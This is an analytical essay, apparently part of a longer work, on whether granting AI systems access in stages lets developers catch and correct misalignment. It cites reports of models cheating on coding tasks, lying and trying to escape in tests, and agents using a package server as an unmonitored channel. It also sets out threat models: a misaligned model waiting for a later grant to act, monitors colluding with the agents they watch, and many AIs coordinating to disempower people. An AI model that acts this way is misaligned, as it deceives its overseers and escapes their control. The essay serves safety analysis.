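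Paul Christiano (2022), an AI alignment researcher, makes the general case for learning this way in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can still learn about it from experiments and failures beforehand. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, for example. He also expects developers to keep training AIs as their intelligence gradually increases, so a training method wouldn't have to survive one drastic jump in intelligence. Carlsmith likewise says that people can learn from failures short of an existential catastrophe, for instance by catching an AI trying to take over.

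In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, Sam Marks says that how much people gain from preparing with weaker AIs depends on how long they have with those AIs, how well they use the time, and how similar the weaker AIs are to the stronger ones. With staged access, the weaker and stronger systems are similar because they share the same weights. The developer can also choose how long each stage lasts, but a schedule doesn't ensure that anyone uses the time well.

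Christiano also worries that companies may not have to solve alignment until it is too late. Failures usually force people to fix technical problems, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. If a stage goes smoothly, the firm may earn money from it and move on without asking why it went smoothly.

### Catching and fixing misalignment

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes how a developer might use these chances to correct mistakes. It concerns early artificial general intelligence, meaning systems about as good as human experts in at least some key fields. It argues that developers probably won't understand alignment well enough in time to align these systems by design, but that they can get good at noticing when they have failed.

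The developer audits the model several times during fine-tuning, using many methods in parallel, including studying the network's internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds the fine-tuning as far as necessary and tries again. Once the model appears well aligned, the developer rolls it out, keeps monitoring it, and goes back to fixing it if a serious warning sign appears. In a limited early example, Anthropic reports that it found partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheating on coding tasks and partially corrected this by adjusting the training.

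The strategy relies on two hopes. The loop has to end after a fairly small number of attempts, and a model that gets through it has to be very likely to be aligned. The trouble is that repeated testing also selects for models that the tests can't catch. Let $b$ be the share of training attempts that produce a misaligned model, and $e$ the chance that such a model passes every audit. If aligned models always pass and the developer retrains until something does, the chance that the final model is misaligned is

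$$\frac{b\,e}{b\,e + (1-b)}.$$

If each audit method independently misses half of all misaligned models, the results are as follows.

| Share of attempts that are misaligned | Two methods | Six methods |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 69% | 12% |

So a handful of audits can be quite reassuring if alignment is fairly easy, but much less so if it is hard. The formula also understates the risk because it treats every attempt as independent. A developer who keeps whichever change stops the alarm may increase $e$ each time. Anthropic thinks that a developer with excellent versions of all its proposed methods might run the loop thousands of times without much harm, but that with only two or three methods, even a handful of loops could end badly.

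Staged access would fit at the monitoring step, where the developer can withdraw a grant to limit the damage while working on a fix. But retraining produces a different model, so months of good behaviour with a company login become only indirect evidence about how the new model will behave. The repaired model should probably go back to an early stage, which would make each correction slow and tempt the developer to skip it.

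### When people can withdraw a grant

Granting access in stages helps people correct mistakes only if one party controls the grants, failures show up early, and people can revoke a grant before its effects become permanent.

| Case | Does one party control the grants? | Do failures show early? | Can people revoke a grant in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released weights | No | Only if users report them | Not across all copies |
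| Competing deployers | Each controls only its own | Often, but companies may not share them | Each can, but rivals may carry on |
| A model that waits | Possibly | No | Only if people act before it does |

A developer could serve a model through its own interface for two years, widen access carefully and then publish the weights. Publication would be a very large last step, because users could then give the model every tool and permission that the earlier stages had withheld. The two years would still help the developer decide whether to publish.

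When deployers compete, the difficulty is mostly the pressure to move through the stages quickly. A company that watches each stage for three months may lose customers to one that watches for three days. Anthropic acknowledges that its approach depends on competition and regulation leaving developers as much time as they need, and that investigating risks thoroughly is more prudent when a company has some assurance that others aren't taking much greater risks. But competition also produces more failures to learn from, and the essay recommends that developers share the lessons.

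Even a sole developer has to notice a failure before it can respond. Revocation works only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{withdraw}} < t_{\text{permanent}},$$

where the times run from the start of the failure. People did correct the failures in the 2026 tests, but some took about three months to notice. If a firm widens access every two weeks and takes three months to notice a failure, it will make about six more grants before it learns that the first one went wrong. Each stage should therefore last longer than the likely delay in noticing, which a firm can estimate from its past incidents. (That estimate leaves out failures nobody has found yet, so it will tend to be too short.)

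Cancelling an agent's login also doesn't take back passwords it has already copied or money it has already sent. And people may be unwilling to withdraw access even when they can. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay worries about processes that people *won't* stop, as well as those they can't. For example, a company that has dismissed its accounts department may find it very hard to take the accounts back from an AI.

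### A model that waits for a better opportunity

A model that intends to misbehave may prefer to do so after a later grant. Say it has a 5% chance of success now and would have a 60% chance after the last stage. If it gets only one attempt and cares only about succeeding, it does better to wait as long as

$$r \times 0.60 > 0.05,$$

where $r$ is its chance of still being in use by then with its aims unchanged. It would wait if $r$ were anything above about 8%. Making the steps smaller doesn't help, because a patient model compares acting now with acting at the end of the schedule. Retraining or replacing models often might provoke an early attempt, but only if the model expects very little chance of lasting.

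Christiano argues that we should expect fewer surprises because developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things. This selects strongly against the kind of AI Yudkowsky often imagines, which hides how capable it is while it waits to cause trouble. People should therefore see an AI do something slightly less impressive before one can build molecular machinery.

This argument is good for hidden abilities but much weaker for hidden aims. A model can do all the work its developer wants and still be waiting for more access. Christiano himself accepts that, at some level of capability, AIs with a very wide range of motives would perform well in training to preserve their influence. So staged access should help people discover what a model can do, but it should be less help in discovering what the model would do with a better opportunity.

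Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any warnings will be clear. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book, points out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. Models have already lied and tried to escape in laboratory tests, which by their account drew little reaction. They add that any disaster people survive will probably involve a fairly weak AI, so people may draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used an AI to make a biological weapon, companies might conclude that they should hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

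Yudkowsky and Soares also question whether AI companies understand their systems well enough to learn from failures. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA concluded that the probable cause was worn insulation on a wire near a leaky coolant pipe, and that the cabin's pure-oxygen atmosphere had made the fire worse. It rebuilt the spacecraft, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. But when an AI misbehaves, they say, its developer mostly retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without discovering exactly what went wrong inside.

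The contrast seems fair for models but less so for access. When OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package server, the route was a flaw in ordinary software, which engineers could trace and repair much as NASA did. They could trace much less well why the agents used it. In a staged programme, people would probably learn to build better barriers faster than they learned to build better-behaved models. That would be worthwhile, but a useful grant eventually has to give the model access to something valuable inside the barrier.

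### Why gradual change doesn't settle the matter

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a larger reward, but the top rung, which nobody can see, explodes and kills everyone. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, replies that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest a single threshold beyond which recovery is impossible.

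Yudkowsky answered in the comments that reaching the threshold gradually makes no difference, because people can learn from failures below it but a failure above it kills them. However many steps they take, they still have to generalise from the safe side to the lethal one. He makes a related point about speed in *Irretrievability*. The German advance into France was continuous, with one battalion crossing after another, but France couldn't rebuild its forts between battalions.

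Applied to access, his reply means that if the tenth grant would let a model take over, the first nine tested it only while it was unable to. This is true even if the tenth grant is tiny. Staging can provide more and perhaps better evidence from the period when mistakes are survivable, but none from after the model becomes able to take over.

Commenters on the essay, which Yudkowsky published in May 2026, mostly accepted this but disagreed about what follows from it. One argued that the dispute is quantitative, since everyone thinks some lessons carry over, and that the essay's historical analogies can't show how many will for AI. Another defended Yudkowsky, saying he has always asked whether people will learn *enough*, so showing that they will learn something doesn't answer him. Marks agreed that the disagreement was quantitative and said the essay hadn't changed his mind about how useful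 preparation would be.

The same discussion suggests what the numbers might depend on. One commenter thought that, on Yudkowsky's view, a single important difference between the safe and lethal conditions would probably be fatal, while optimists expect either fewer such differences or more tolerance for them. Suppose there are 20 respects in which conditions might differ, and an independent chance in each that the difference defeats the safety measures. If that chance is 1%, the measures survive all 20 with probability

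$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82.$$

If it is 10%, they survive with probability $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. People who disagree modestly about each difference can therefore disagree widely about the overall chance of survival.

A later grant should involve fewer such differences than a new model, but it still leaves the one that worries Yudkowsky most, the option to take over. A developer could at least measure how well its lessons carry over between survivable stages, by predicting the model's behaviour at each new stage and checking the prediction. If it were often wrong about small grants, it would have no business making a large one. A perfect record would be harder to interpret. By Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a run of results, nine correct predictions out of nine give the tenth a probability of

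$$\frac{9+1}{9+2} \approx 91\%.$$

Even if the tenth stage is no different in kind from the others, that leaves a 9% chance of error, which is far too high for a grant that might be critical.

### Why small steps need a cumulative limit

A firm might decide that any grant needs a full review if it raises a model's effective capability by more than 10%. It then makes ten grants, each of which raises capability by 8%. None needs a review, but together they multiply effective capability by

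$$1.08^{10} \approx 2.16.$$

If the model started at half the danger threshold, nine grants would leave it just below and the tenth would carry it over.

| Grants made | Capability compared with the last full test | Share of the danger threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.08 | 54% |
| 2 | 1.17 | 58% |
| 6 | 1.59 | 79% |
| 9 | 2.00 | 99.95% |
| 10 | 2.16 | 108% |

Lowering the limit for each grant doesn't solve this. With a 5% limit, fifteen grants of just under 5% each would also roughly double capability. The firm needs to limit the total increase since the last full test. A 10% limit on that total would require a review before the second grant, and a 50% limit would require one before the sixth.

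Each comparison has to start from the last full test. If a quick check after every grant resets that starting point, the cumulative limit becomes a limit on single grants again. The firm should also test the whole set-up, because two grants that each seem to add 8% may add far more in combination.

Measurement error is another reason to look at the total gain. If a test result can easily be off by 10% in either direction, the test can't reliably detect a single 8% gain. Reviewers who compared each stage only with the one before might report no clear change ten times in a row, even though ten such gains would roughly double the result, which the same test would easily detect.

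A cumulative limit requires someone to track the total access granted. A firm can do this for its own agent, but the total that matters may be the sum across thousands of firms.

### Many deployers and no critical grant

Carlsmith counts copies of one model with shared aims as a single agent, but many deployers may use models from different developers, or copies with different aims. Carlsmith distinguishes three ways such AIs could be able to disempower humanity together, although none could alone.

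- In a **coordination** case, some set of AIs would succeed if they worked together, and they are able to do so.
- In a **short-term correlation** case, they would succeed without coordinating if they all sought power within a fairly short time.
- In a **long-term correlation** case, the same is true even if their attempts are spread over a long time.

Twenty companies might each give an AI control of one important service, such as a regional power grid, a port or a payment system. Each company could review its own grant carefully and correctly conclude that its AI couldn't take over much. But together, the twenty AIs might control enough to disempower everyone. Reviewing each grant separately can't reveal this, because no single grant creates that power.

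To keep AIs from coordinating, Carlsmith suggests denying them the means to do so, such as channels that people can't monitor. This may be harder than it sounds, since OpenAI's agents found such a channel in a server meant to distribute software. He also notes that people may need powerful AIs to restrain other powerful AIs, for example to stop an AI hacker or to supervise work that people can't follow. A staged programme that relies on AI monitors therefore adds to the total access that AIs have. If the monitors could coordinate with the agents they watch, the programme would have helped create the advantage it was meant to prevent. Carlsmith thinks people can rely less on AI monitors by using AI systems that aren't agents, conventional software that people can verify, and human reviewers.

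One commenter on his essay objects that this kind of reasoning about future agents is nearly hopeless. Someone in the 1950s might have expected an assistant in every phone to be able to take over the world, the commenter argues, yet nobody worries that copies of Siri will coordinate to give everyone wrong directions. The commenter concedes that Siri isn't capable of threatening coordination, but expects people to understand AIs much better by the time AIs are capable of it. That is possible, but it again depends on how much people learn in time.

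Carlsmith considers short-term correlation even harder to avoid, because cutting off communication doesn't prevent it. AIs could all act at about the same time because of a war or a natural disaster, or because they saw another AI act first. A shared trigger can make simultaneous failures much more likely. Suppose each of the twenty AIs has a 1% chance of failing in any week, and people can correct up to four failures at once. If the failures are independent, the chance of five or more in one week is about one in 700,000. If a crisis raises each AI's chance to 30% for that week, the chance of five or more is about 76%.

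This kind of failure needn't begin with an AI that wants power. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Christiano imagines a few automated systems failing after a local shock. Their failures make the shock worse and push more systems into conditions they weren't trained for. Frightened people then make further mistakes as they improvise. Staged access gives little warning of this if every stage takes place in ordinary times.

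Long-term correlation leaves more room for correction than short-term correlation. If one AI seeks power six months after another, people may have contained the first by the time the second begins. Carlsmith therefore thinks it is easier to keep AIs from ever gaining an advantage that works across attempts so far apart. But such an advantage would be more dangerous than the short-term kind, because the AIs' attempts wouldn't have to come close together. Revoking access promptly matters a great deal here, since each failure that people reverse is one fewer that can accumulate.

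Limiting any of these totals requires knowing roughly how much access AIs have across all deployers, which no single developer can see. A regulator could ask the operators of important services to report which functions they have handed to AIs and whether staff could still run those functions by hand. Operators could also use different models and avoid all extending access at the same time. They would still have to decide in advance what to switch off in an emergency, when they would also most want to keep the systems running.
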